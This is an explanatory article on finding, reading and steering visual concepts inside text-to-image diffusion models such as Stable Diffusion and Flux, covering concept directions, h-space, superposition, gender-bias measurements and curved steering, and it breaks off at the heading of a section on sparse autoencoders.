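# Finding, reading and editing visual concepts inside text-to-image diffusion models

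## How a text-to-image diffusion model works and what can be read inside it

A text-to-image diffusion model is a set of neural networks that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It starts with random noise and removes the noise in steps, each influenced by the prompt. Developers train the model on images with captions, without programming in definitions of things like houses or weddings. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the pictures fit the words. What the model has learned about houses, painting styles or the dress of a particular country exists only in those weights and in the vectors, or lists of numbers, that the networks compute with them.

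Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside neural networks. Here, they want to know which vectors correspond to which visual content, and whether changing a vector changes the picture as expected. They need the model's weights to do this, so most of what they know comes from models with published weights, such as the Stable Diffusion family. Outsiders can usually judge a closed commercial system only by its images.

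### From the prompt to the pixels

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open model still used in many interpretability experiments, can turn the prompt "a house by a river" into an image. It has the parts that *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) lists for models of this type: a text encoder, a denoising network and a decoder.

The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pads the list to 77 places. It computes a vector of 768 numbers for each place, and the 77 × 768 array is the text embedding. The prompt here has five words, so most places hold padding. The encoder passes information between places, so the vector for "river" also reflects the words before it.

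The program then draws a random array of 64 × 64 × 4 numbers, which is the image latent in its noisiest state. (Both array sizes appear in the sample code of *DreamReader*, a toolkit for experiments inside such models, by Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026).) The idea of running diffusion on a compressed array instead of on pixels comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021). They first trained an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that shrinks an image and a decoder that restores it. A 512 × 512 colour image has 786,432 numbers and its latent has 16,384, one forty-eighth as many. They argued that most of the information in a digital image describes detail too fine for people to notice, and that the autoencoder removes this detail so the denoising network can use its capacity for what the picture contains and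 how the parts fit together. If they are right, the denoising network is a better place to look for a concept than the decoder.

That denoising network, the image network, is a U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.5. A U-Net shrinks its input through several levels and then enlarges it again. To train it, developers take the latent of a real image, mix in random noise $\epsilon$, and adjust the weights so that the network predicts the noise:

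$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent, $t$ the noise level, $c$ the text embedding and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's prediction. Image generation starts from a random array with no real picture underneath. The network predicts the noise in the array, a sampling routine removes part of it, and the network runs again on what remains. Versions 1.x and 2.x of Stable Diffusion typically need around 50 rounds. SDXL Turbo, which its developers trained to imitate SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, in fewer rounds, typically needs one to four. The decoder then converts the finished latent into 512 × 512 × 3 pixel values in a single pass.

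Newer models change the recipe a little. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, connect image and noise by a straight line:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t = 0.75$ the array is one quarter image latent and three quarters noise. The network learns to predict the direction of the line, $\epsilon - z_0$, and generation follows that direction back from $t = 1$ to $t = 0$. At $t = 1$ the input is pure noise, so the best guess about the image is an average over the training data or, with a prompt, over images that fit the prompt. For a house by a river, that average might be a light area above a darker one, without windows or reeds. This probably partly explains why early steps set the coarse structure and late steps refine the detail, a pattern that *Residualized Temporal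 Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) takes from earlier work. The same edit can therefore have different effects at step 3 and step 40.

### Turning up the influence of the prompt

Most of these models strengthen the effect of the prompt with classifier-free guidance, a method from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training the developers replace the prompt with an empty one at random, so a single network learns to denoise with and without a description. During generation the network runs both ways at every step, and the program combines the two predictions:

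$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + \gamma\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

At a scale $\gamma$ of 0, the prompt has no effect, and at a scale of 1, the formula gives the ordinary prompted prediction. Above 1, it exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) uses a scale of 8 for its comparison images, which means eight times the prompted prediction minus seven times the unprompted one. *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) explains that a larger scale can improve the match with the prompt but reduce diversity. For an open prompt like "a house", less diversity may well mean fewer kinds of house, so any test for stereotypes should report its guidance scale.

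Guidance also affects how much an edit to the network changes the combined prediction. If an edit shifts only the prompted prediction by $\delta$, the combined prediction shifts by $\gamma\delta$, which is $8\delta$ at a guidance scale of 8. If the edit shifts both predictions by $\delta$, the combined prediction shifts by only $\delta$. Two experiments that add the same vector at the same layer can therefore get effects of very different sizes if one edits only the prompted run and the other edits both.

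### How text enters the image network

In a U-Net the prompt comes in mainly through cross-attention layers, which sit at several depths. Rombach and colleagues write the operation as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

The network computes a query vector (a row of $Q$) for every position in the image, and a key and a value (rows of $K$ and $V$) for every position in the text embedding. The product $QK^\top$ gives a score for each pair of image and text positions. Dividing the scores by the square root of $d$, the length of a query, keeps them in a workable range. Softmax then turns the scores for each image position into weights that add up to 1. For example, the weights for a position near the bottom of the picture might be 0.6 for "river", 0.1 for "house" and 0.3 for the rest of the text combined. The output at that position is the sum of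 the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

Two properties of this arrangement make U-Nets convenient to study. First, the text embedding stays the same throughout, because information flows only from text to image. Second, a researcher can collect the weights on "river" from all image positions and draw them as a map over the picture. The map shows where the image network used the vector at the "river" position, but that vector also carries information from other words, so the map is slightly less specific to "river" than it seems.

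SDXL receives the prompt through cross-attention and also through a pooled text embedding, one vector that summarises the whole prompt. If you blocked the word "river" in every cross-attention layer, it could still affect the image through the pooled embedding. Stable Diffusion 1.5 receives the prompt only through cross-attention.

Many newer models replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which cuts the latent into patches and passes them, as a sequence of tokens, through a stack of identical blocks. Joint attention, which Esser and colleagues introduced with Stable Diffusion 3, makes text and image harder to separate. Switching to a transformer does not do this by itself, since SDXL's U-Net already contains transformer blocks, and earlier text-to-image diffusion transformers, according to *TIDE* (2026), mainly used cross-attention. In each block of Stable Diffusion 3, the network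 computes queries, keys and values for image tokens and text tokens with separate weights, joins the two sequences, applies one attention operation to the combined sequence, and splits the result back into text and image. For a 1024 × 1024 image, the model's latent is 128 × 128 × 16. Patches of 2 × 2 make 4,096 image tokens, and in the version with 24 blocks and 2 billion parameters each token is a vector of 1,536 numbers.

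*Seg4Diff* (2025) distinguishes four interactions inside that one operation: image positions draw on other image positions and on text positions, and text positions draw on image positions and on other text positions. The flow from image to text, which a cross-attention U-Net lacks, means that the network rewrites the text vectors in every block. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) also stresses this difference. Halfway through the stack, the vector at the "river" position depends on the noisy picture as well as on the prompt. At the next denoising step, the text stream starts again from the encoder's output, but the picture it mixes with has changed.

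Flux, an open model from Black Forest Labs, has some blocks that keep separate weights for text and image, as in Stable Diffusion 3, and others that apply the same weights to both (*Untwisting RoPE*, 2026). *FAIRFLOW* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such models no longer have a clear boundary between text conditioning and image generation, and that methods built on cross-attention maps or on the narrow middle of the U-Net do not work on them. This is a little too strong for the maps, because the part of joint attention in which image positions draw on text still gives one weight per position and word, which researchers can plot as before. These maps must be interpreted differently, though, because the text vectors also carry image information after the first block.

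### Which text encoder a model uses

The encoders have changed along with the image networks. Podell et al. and Esser et al. describe these changes for the Stable Diffusion models discussed below, and *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) covers a recent model from Alibaba's Qwen team.

| Model | Image network | Text encoder | Route of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | U-Net, 860 million parameters | CLIP ViT-L | Cross-attention |
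| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | U-Net, 865 million | OpenCLIP ViT-H | Cross-attention |
| SDXL | U-Net, 2.6 billion | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | Cross-attention and pooled vector |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Transformer, up to 8 billion | CLIP ViT-L, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG and T5 | Joint attention and pooled vector |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | Transformer | Qwen3-VL | Joint attention |

CLIP is a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions, and OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of it. T5 is a language model trained only on text. Qwen3-VL is a vision-language model, which takes both text and pictures as input. What a text embedding may contain depends on the model that produced it. CLIP's vector for "wedding" comes from training on photographs of weddings, so it can already contain visual associations, whereas T5 could learn such associations only from what people write. A result about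 the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 is therefore weak evidence for a claim about Qwen-Image-2.0.

### Three arrays that go by the name "latent"

The word "latent" has several meanings in the literature on diffusion models, so a claim about a concept "in the latent space" can refer to any of them.

The image latent is the array that the model denoises and then decodes. One can decode it at any step to see the unfinished picture. This shows when a roof or a shoreline becomes recognisable but gives little information about the computation that produced it.

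The text encoder produces the text embedding before the image network runs, and this embedding can show what the encoder associates with a word. Chen and colleagues, who study stereotypes about occupations, point out that an encoder may place certain occupations closer to particular demographic attributes. They treat the image network as a separate possible source of bias. Training on skewed pictures can make it favour the majority's appearance whatever the text embedding contains, so examining the embedding alone would miss this bias.

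An activation is the vector that one layer of the image network computes at one image position and one denoising step. Researchers study activations to try to learn what the network computes between receiving the prompt and finishing the picture. At its coarsest level, the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.5 works on an 8 × 8 grid, so one layer there produces 64 vectors per step, or 3,200 over 50 steps, and guidance doubles that number. Many of these vectors largely repeat those from neighbouring steps. Yeung and colleagues recorded such a layer at six points of a 50-step run and fitted a linear rule that predicts each recording from the one before. The rule explained 67% of the variance at the later points. Finding a concept at several successive steps is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks, because much of the later activation is carried over from earlier steps.

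### What researchers mean by a concept

In this literature a concept is a property that some images or prompts have and others lack, and that a researcher can specify by a word or by examples. It can be an object (a river), a style (watercolour), an attribute (spectacles) or something as loose as the look of a place. Much of the work adds an assumption about how a network stores such properties. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, state it as the linear representation hypothesis:

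$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

Under the linear representation hypothesis, the activation $h$ for an input $x$ is roughly a sum of fixed directions $w_j$, one per concept, each weighted by how strongly its concept is present in the input, $\rho_j(x)$. Whether this holds has to be tested for each network and property. "Concept" can mean either the property or its direction, depending on the sentence.

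A network represents a concept if one can recover the concept from its activations. The usual test is a probe, a small model that tries to predict something from an activation, such as whether the prompt mentioned a river. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but a failed one is weaker evidence than people often assume, because the probe may be too simple to recover the information. Shi and colleagues work through a case in which two rare concepts are stored as opposite directions on a single line. A linear probe never explains more than half the variance of either concept, while a simple nonlinear rule recovers both almost perfectly.

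Showing that a network uses a concept takes more than finding it in an activation, because information can be there without affecting the image. A test of use has to change the activation and check what happens to the image. Prakash and colleagues trained an edit on roughly a thousand pairs of prompts with and without spectacles and applied it to SDXL Turbo. For the prompt "photo of Simba" the edit worked in the U-Net's shrinking half, for "photo of Jack Sparrow" it worked best in the enlarging half, and on other prompts it was unreliable. The experiment shows that an edit can make the network draw spectacles, but not whether the network draws them the same way when a user asks for them in the prompt.

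The label a researcher gives a direction can also be wrong. A researcher who sees rivers in the images associated with a direction may label it "river", but the direction might respond to any pale band winding through a landscape, including roads. The label would still fit most of the examples. Shi and colleagues note that a network need not use a feature that people can describe well in words. A network may also rely on a feature that nobody has a word for, such as some regularity in how pictures of a region look.

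### Three concepts in two dimensions

If every concept had its own coordinate in the activation, reading a network would be tedious but simple. Networks appear to store more concepts than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Shi and colleagues give a small example with three directions in a plane, 120° apart. Let them stand for house, river and snow:

$$w_{\text{house}} = (1,\,0),\quad w_{\text{river}} = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad w_{\text{snow}} = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

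We can read a concept by taking the inner product of the activation with the concept's direction and counting negative results as zero. If only the river is present, at strength 1, the three results are −½ for house, 1 for river and −½ for snow. Setting the negative values to zero gives the correct strength for each concept, so in this example two numbers store three concepts without error.

This works only when one concept is present at a time. If house and river are both present at strength 1, the activation is (½, √3/2), and the readings are ½ for house, ½ for river and −1 for snow. If all three are present equally, the directions cancel and the activation is the same as for an empty scene, so no method of reading can tell those two cases apart. A network can tolerate such collisions if the concepts that share dimensions rarely occur together.

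Single coordinates are misleading here as well. The first number in the activation rises with house and falls with both river and snow, so no single word describes it. Such a coordinate is called polysemantic. Polysemanticity does not prove superposition, because if two concept directions at right angles are rotated together by 45°, each coordinate responds to both concepts even though the directions don't overlap. To test for superposition, one has to check whether the concept directions themselves overlap.

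Overlap also causes errors in editing. The point (½, √3/2), which stands for a house with a river, equals $-w_{\text{snow}}$. Subtracting the snow direction at strength 1 from the activation of an empty scene, (0, 0), therefore gives that point and raises the house and river readings from 0 to ½. In a real image network, the directions are unknown and there may be thousands of them, so researchers have to estimate them from the activations. They often use sparse autoencoders, a method that *One-Step is Enough* (2024) brought from language models to SDXL Turbo.

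## Concept directions in the image network

Before researchers applied sparse autoencoders to image models, they looked for one direction at a time, and many still do. A concept direction is a vector that should add or strengthen one visual attribute when a researcher adds it to an activation in the image network. The researcher picks a layer, runs the model as usual, and replaces the activation $x$ at that layer with

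$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the concept direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. A strength of 0 leaves the image unchanged, and a negative strength should weaken the attribute. This operation is called steering. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) observe that steering methods for image models find $v$ in many ways but all apply this rule, with the same $v$ at every strength.

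### Finding a smile by subtraction

Suppose a layer produced only three numbers for each image. Two smiling faces give (2, 5, 1) and (4, 1, 2), which average to (3, 3, 1.5). Two neutral faces give (1, 4, 0) and (1, 2, 1), which average to (1, 3, 0.5). Subtracting the neutral average from the smiling one gives

$$v_{\text{smile}} = (2,\,0,\,1)$$

A new neutral face has the activation (0, 6, 2). Adding the direction at strength 1 gives (2, 6, 3), which the later layers should turn into the same face with a smile. Strength 0.5 gives (1, 6, 2.5), which should produce a smile half as strong.

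The second number varies a lot among the four people, but it averages 3 in both groups, so it cancels out. This is luck with only four faces, but with hundreds, anything unrelated to smiling should mostly cancel. Anything that tends to go with smiling remains in $v_{\text{smile}}$. If the third number varied with age and the smiling people in the sample happened to be older, adding $v_{\text{smile}}$ would also age the new face. Researchers call this entanglement.

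The steering strength also needs tuning. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) applies the same kind of rule to the text embedding, where weak steering barely changes the picture and strong steering makes its content drift from the original.

### The bottleneck of the U-Net

Most early work on concept directions in diffusion models used the narrowest layer of the U-Net, the bottleneck. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) named its activations h-space. At each denoising step, these activations form an array of 1,280 × 8 × 8 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1,280 × 32 × 32 in SDXL.

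To edit an existing picture, Kwon and colleagues ran the sampling routine backwards to find the noise from which the model would rebuild it, then denoised that noise with altered bottleneck activations. Each denoising step combines an estimate of the finished image with a term that points back towards the current noisy array. They used the altered activations for the estimate and the original ones for the other term. According to *GeoNaviDiff* (2026), the edit applies only in the early part of the run. Ordinary steps follow, and the sampler adds a little fresh noise in the last stretch, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the quality boosting interval in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*.

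For each attribute, Kwon and colleagues trained a small network to predict the shift, rather than computing it by averaging. They used CLIP to check whether the image now matched a text description more closely.

In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) list three properties that made h-space attractive. A direction has the same effect on different images, its length controls the strength of the effect, and directions for different attributes can be added. They also simplified the procedure by using the altered activation for both terms, which weakens the edit but needs one pass through the network per step instead of two.

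H-space holds only part of the information about an image, because some of a U-Net's connections carry detail around the bottleneck. When Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck activations of two generated faces, the images exchanged high-level properties such as gender but kept their own backgrounds. If a search of h-space fails to find a background property, the model may well represent it elsewhere.

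Researchers still use h-space. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) uses it to transfer an artist's style, and reports that the activations for different artists form separate clusters at every noise level compared.

### Directions from labelled examples

Haas and colleagues worked with a model trained on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities. This model takes no prompt and only generates faces. They generated a large number of them, stored the bottleneck activations, and ran a separate classifier that scored each face for 40 attributes. For each attribute they took the highest-scoring faces as positive examples and the lowest-scoring ones as negative examples, and computed

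$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(q_i^+ - q_i^-\right)$$

where $q_i^+$ and $q_i^-$ are the activations of the positive and negative examples. This is the smile calculation again with longer vectors. In h-space a few labelled examples gave a stable smile direction. The same calculation on the initial noise needed more than 200.

Many of these directions were badly entangled. To separate them, Haas and colleagues subtracted from each direction the part that lies along the others. For two directions the formula is

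$$v_{1\perp 2} = v_1 - \frac{\langle v_1, v_2\rangle}{\lVert v_2\rVert^2}\,v_2$$

In the invented example, if (0, 0, 1) is the direction for age, removing it from (2, 0, 1) leaves (2, 0, 0), a smile without ageing. To test how well this works in a real network, the researchers edited 100 random faces, used CLIP to measure how much each edit changed five attributes, and repeated the experiment ten times.

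| Direction | Change in its own attribute | Largest change in another attribute | Own attribute, after separation | Largest other change, after separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | Gender, 0.31 | 0.24 | Glasses, 0.20 |
| Glasses | 0.32 | Age, 0.68 | 0.38 | Hat, 0.36 |
| Age | 0.74 | Gender, 0.66 | 0.59 | Glasses, 0.38 |
| Gender | 0.66 | Age, 0.58 | 0.39 | Smile, 0.20 |
| Hat | 0.41 | Gender, 0.66 | 0.44 | Smile, 0.13 |

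Before the separation, the directions for smile, glasses and hat each changed some other attribute more than their own. Afterwards, each had its largest effect on its own attribute, so the subtraction helped. However, the glasses direction's effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36, almost as large as its effect on glasses. Making two vectors perpendicular does not guarantee that their effects will stay separate in later layers. Some of the measured entanglement may also come from CLIP's own associations rather than from the face model.

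### Directions without labels

Searching with labels finds only attributes that somebody thought to label. Principal component analysis needs no labels because it finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Haas and colleagues generated random faces, collected the bottleneck activations at each step, and computed their principal components. Moving the activations along several of the strongest components changed pose, gender, age or smile. Moving them the same distance in random directions barely changed the image, and moving them further degraded it. The components were harder to interpret in models of churches and bedrooms, whose images vary more in layout.

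Another approach uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. If increasing one input by 0.1 changes the output by 0.3, and increasing another by the same amount changes it by 0.05, the first input has more influence. In a real network, the most influential direction usually combines changes to many inputs, and singular value decomposition of the Jacobian finds it.

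Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, applied this to the encoder, the half of the U-Net that leads from the noisy image to the bottleneck. With $J$ as the Jacobian of the encoder, they looked for the small change $u$ to the noisy image that makes

$$\lVert Ju\rVert^2 = u^\top J^\top J u$$

as large as possible among changes of the same length. This gives directions for one image at a time. At the start of denoising, the strongest directions for different images resembled each other enough that Park and colleagues could average them into directions that work on any image. Near the end, many directions have similar influence, and averaging becomes unreliable. The effects of the directions followed the same coarse-to-fine order as denoising itself.

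Haas and colleagues used the Jacobian of the other half of the network, from the bottleneck to the predicted noise. With it they found small local changes that did not appear among the principal components, such as closing the eyes or raising the eyebrows. Directions computed on one face had similar effects on others.

With all these methods, a person has to look at the edited images and decide what each direction does. A direction with a large effect also may not mean anything. Zhang and colleagues found this when they trained one network to produce a set of shifts in h-space and a second to guess, from the images before and after, which shift had been applied. This should reward shifts that are easy to tell apart. On a model of handwritten digits, the shifts instead turned every digit into some fixed, meaningless pattern, which made the guessing easy. The method worked after they added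 a third network that penalised unrealistic images.

### Directions from prompts

Text-to-image models make this simpler because a researcher can specify the concept in words. *SCALEX* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2025) gives the model a prompt, records the bottleneck activation, and uses it as the prompt's vector. The difference between the vectors for "a portrait of a woman" and "a portrait of a man" is a concept direction, and no one has to train a classifier or label the direction afterwards. Recording one prompt takes about 1.1 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 6.3 seconds on SDXL, so researchers can compare thousands of prompts.

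Besides the prompt, the activation depends on the denoising step and on the seed, the number that fixes the initial noise. To reduce the influence of the step, Zeng and colleagues attach a latent consistency model, an add-on trained to predict the finished image directly from any noise level, and keep only the activation from its first prediction. To control for the seed, *Decoding Diffusion* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2024), the forerunner of SCALEX, compares only vectors from the same seed and then averages the differences over many seeds.

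In a test of whether the directions also apply to the ordinary model, adding the woman-minus-man direction to Stable Diffusion 1.5 without the add-on changed the pictures as expected. With the add-on, the same kind of edit turned a king, a farmer and a scientist into women. Both results are example pictures, with no success rate given.

A vector may contain more than the researcher asked for in the prompt. The "woman minus man" vector includes every consistent difference between the two sets of pictures, which could include hair, clothing or pose. Zeng and colleagues regard such extras as associations the model has learned, which makes sense if the aim is to study bias. But someone who wants to change only one attribute faces the entanglement problem again.

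The method also works without the bottleneck. *SHIFT* (2026) computes directions in diffusion transformers from pairs of prompts such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style". It records the vectors of the text tokens after a block, averages the differences separately for each token position, and reuses the result from the first denoising step at all later steps. Researchers had already steered language models with directions from contrasting prompts, as *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) describes.

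### What SCALEX found about bias

Zeng and colleagues asked whether a profession without a stated gender is closer to the male or the female version in h-space. They wrote ten descriptions for each of ten professions and made versions with "male" and "female" added. Then they computed

$$\Delta = d(h_f, h_0) - d(h_m, h_0)$$

where $h_0$, $h_f$ and $h_m$ are the vectors for the neutral, female and male prompts. The cosine distance $d$ is 0 when two vectors point the same way and grows with the angle between them. A positive $\Delta$ means that the neutral prompt is closer to the male version. They also generated images from the neutral prompts and used CLIP to count how many showed women. Here are six of the ten professions:

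| Profession | $\Delta$, SD 1.5 | Images of women, SD 1.5 | $\Delta$, SDXL | Images of women, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −0.0003 | 58% | 0.0107 | 60% |
| Chef | 0.0138 | 12% | 0.0185 | 3% |
| Lawyer | 0.0145 | 25% | 0.0398 | 10% |
| Doctor | 0.0170 | 45% | 0.0371 | 23% |
| Engineer | 0.0394 | 2% | 0.0428 | 7% |
| Pilot | 0.0470 | 2% | 0.0917 | 0% |

Overall, $\Delta$ broadly matches the images. Neutral prompts for pilots and engineers are closest to the male version, and almost all the images show men. The measure is much less reliable for single professions. Chefs have a smaller $\Delta$ than doctors in both models, yet far fewer of the images of chefs show women. Someone who relied on $\Delta$ alone would wrongly conclude that the models treat chefs more evenly than doctors.

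Zeng and colleagues conclude that SDXL is more biased than Stable Diffusion 1.5. The images support this: women make up an average of 15% across the ten professions in SDXL, compared with 22% in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The larger distances in SDXL are weaker evidence, because its bottleneck activation has sixteen times as many numbers and distances in different networks may not be on the same scale.

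The results depend somewhat on the choice of gender words. With "man" and "woman" in place of "male" and "female", the results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated with the original ones at 0.92. With "Mr." and "Ms.", the correlation was 0.72, and only 0.50 in SDXL. Four of the hundred prompts meant to be neutral also contain "his" or "her", including a lawyer "at his desk" and a teacher with "her students". These are too few to explain the pattern, but they could shift the values for those professions.

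For professions, counting images is simpler and more direct. The internal method is more useful when a researcher wants to compare many descriptions or does not know what to look for. Zeng and colleagues ranked descriptions of hairstyles that did not mention gender. A bald head with a groomed beard came out closest to "man" and shoulder-length soft curls closest to "woman". They also ran the captions of 24,700 food pictures through the model and grouped the resulting vectors. Soups, sandwiches and salads formed groups, as expected, but so did food on square plates and, separately, food on rectangular plates.

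They take this as a sign that the model gives a lot of weight to geometry. The method may be partly responsible, because it compares the bottleneck arrays position by position. Prompts that produce similar layouts will therefore count as similar even if the food is different.

### What the linear representation hypothesis assumes

The steering rule depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which treats an activation as a weighted sum of concept directions. That formula combines several premises, and steering needs one more:

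1. Each concept has a direction, and it is the same for every input.
2. The amount of the activation along that direction gives the strength of the concept.
3. Contributions from different concepts add up, so one can change without affecting the rest.
4. Later layers respond to an added direction as they would if the prompt had produced it.

The three properties of h-space that Haas and colleagues list match premises 1 to 3, but the table of entangled directions shows that adding a direction often changes other attributes. Work on language models casts doubt on whether a single direction works for every input. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that the best direction for a concept varied across regions of the activation space. *MetaSteer* (2026) cites other recent evidence that some concepts lie on curved surfaces.

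People often treat two different claims as the same hypothesis. One is that you can detect a concept along a line, meaning that the position of an activation along some direction tells you how strongly the concept is present. The other is that you can travel along a line, meaning that moving from one extreme to the other takes you through the states in between. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which is about models that control robots, shows with a helix that detection does not imply travel:

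$$\varphi(t) = (t,\ \cos t,\ \sin t)$$

Suppose a concept of strength $t$ produces the activation $(t, \cos t, \sin t)$, which traces a helix as $t$ changes. The first number always equals $t$, so a linear probe can read the strength exactly from that number. The straight line from the activation at $t = 0$, (0, 1, 0), to the one at $t = \pi$, (π, −1, 0), has its midpoint at (π/2, 0, 0), but the helix at $t = \pi/2$ is at (π/2, 0, 1). The probe would give the correct strength at the midpoint, even though the network never produces an activation there.

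*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gave language models questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and moved their activations from one day to another, for example from Tuesday to Friday. A straight path led to outputs far from the models' natural ones, while a path along a curved surface fitted to the activations gave smooth transitions in the right order. The choice of path may not matter much for weekdays, because users have no use for a state between Tuesday and Wednesday, but in pictures people often want the states in between, such as wavy hair or a middle-aged face.

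### Five kinds of hair

Butt and colleagues tested the claim about travel in Flux. For each concept they chose five ordered attributes, which for hair were straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily. They generated an image for each attribute, keeping the seed and the rest of the prompt the same. For each image, they recorded what block 18 of FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of the model, adds to the vector at each image position. Block 18 is the last block with separate weights for text and image. When they removed its contribution everywhere, the images lost the attribute.

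Then they drew a line from the average activation of the first attribute to that of the last and measured how far off this line the other three were. On their scale, 0 means that an attribute lies on the line, and 1 means that its displacement from the first attribute is at right angles to the line. All the intermediate attributes scored above 0.4, and most scored above 0.7.

This is strong evidence against a straight path between the ends, but some of the concepts made that result likely. The seasons run from spring through summer to deep winter, and nobody would expect summer to look like a mixture of spring and winter. Similarly, in the life of a butterfly, a chrysalis doesn't look like a halfway point between a caterpillar and a butterfly. The result is more informative for concepts such as hair curliness or beard length, where the five attributes form a scale.

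KANSteer, the method that Butt and colleagues propose, replaces the line with a curve. One part of it, $e$, converts an activation into a single number $z$, its position along the concept. Another part, $\gamma$, converts a position back into a point in activation space. To steer, the program moves the position by $\alpha$ and adds the resulting difference:

$$x' = x + \gamma(e(x)+\alpha) - \gamma(e(x))$$

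On the curve $\gamma(z) = (z, z^2)$, moving from position 0 to 1 adds (1, 1), but moving from 1 to 2 adds (1, 3), so the steering vector depends on where the image already is. If $\gamma$ is a straight line, the formula becomes the ordinary steering rule. KANSteer uses Kolmogorov–Arnold networks to learn a separate curve in $z$ for each of the 3,072 numbers in the activation. Butt and colleagues fitted these curves, and the line they compared them with, to all five attributes.

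They scored the images in several ways. One score, directional CLIP, measures how closely the change in the image matches the change in the text. It subtracts CLIP's vector for the unsteered image from the one for the steered image, subtracts the text vector for the starting attribute from the one for the target, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two differences. A score of 1 means the two changes point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

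FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two collections of images. An image recognition network converts every image into a vector, and the formula compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two collections:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better. In this experiment, the reference images come from the same model, prompted directly for each attribute, so a low FID means that steering produces images similar to those from direct prompting, whether or not they are realistic.

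| Setting | Method | Directional CLIP | FID | Share of activation change left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, 1 step | Line | 0.108 | 47.9 | 0.62 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, 1 step | Curve | 0.170 | 28.6 | 0.47 |
| FLUX.1-dev, 50 steps | Line | 0.053 | 46.7 | 0.54 |
| FLUX.1-dev, 50 steps | Curve | 0.110 | 33.8 | 0.48 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, fitted to three attributes | Line | 0.050 | 89.1 | 0.69 |
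| FLUX.1-schnell, fitted to three attributes | Curve | 0.110 | 61.7 | 0.55 |

Steering along the curve does better than linear steering in every row. In the example pictures, linear steering keeps hair straight for a while and then suddenly curls it, while the curve makes it wavy first. Linear steering does better on some individual concepts, such as autumn on the one-step model, where its directional CLIP score was 0.155 against 0.098 for the curve.

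Since a line is a special case of the curve, the curve should fit five groups of activations at least as well. The tests used new seeds but the same five attributes, and FID scores images by their similarity to prompted images of those attributes. The comparison therefore shows that one fixed direction is too rigid, but not that the network itself moves along this particular curve, or what lies between wavy and curly, where there was no data. Butt and colleagues also did not compare the curve with four short lines joining neighbouring attributes, which might have worked about as well.

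The rows with three attributes partly address the worry about fitting. There the curve was fitted without curly or coily hair, and it still came closer to them than the line did. But its FID was 61.7, more than twice its FID with all five attributes.

Even the better model, the curve, fails to explain 47% of the change in activations between attributes on the one-step diffusion model. The fitted curves are also not very curved. A straight line captures about three quarters of the variation along the curve for hair, and more for facial expression. Butt and colleagues describe linearity as an approximation that holds locally.

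The curve is also of limited practical use, because fitting it requires prompts that produce each intermediate state. A person who wants wavy hair can already type "wavy", and one could not fit the curve for an attribute whose intermediate states have no words.

The experiments cover only versions of Flux, so they don't show how far a fixed direction works in a U-Net. Park and colleagues found that h-space is flatter than the space of noisy images, so a straight line may work over a longer range in h-space. But they measured paths between whole images, not between the stages of one attribute.

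## Sparse features and the autoencoders that find them

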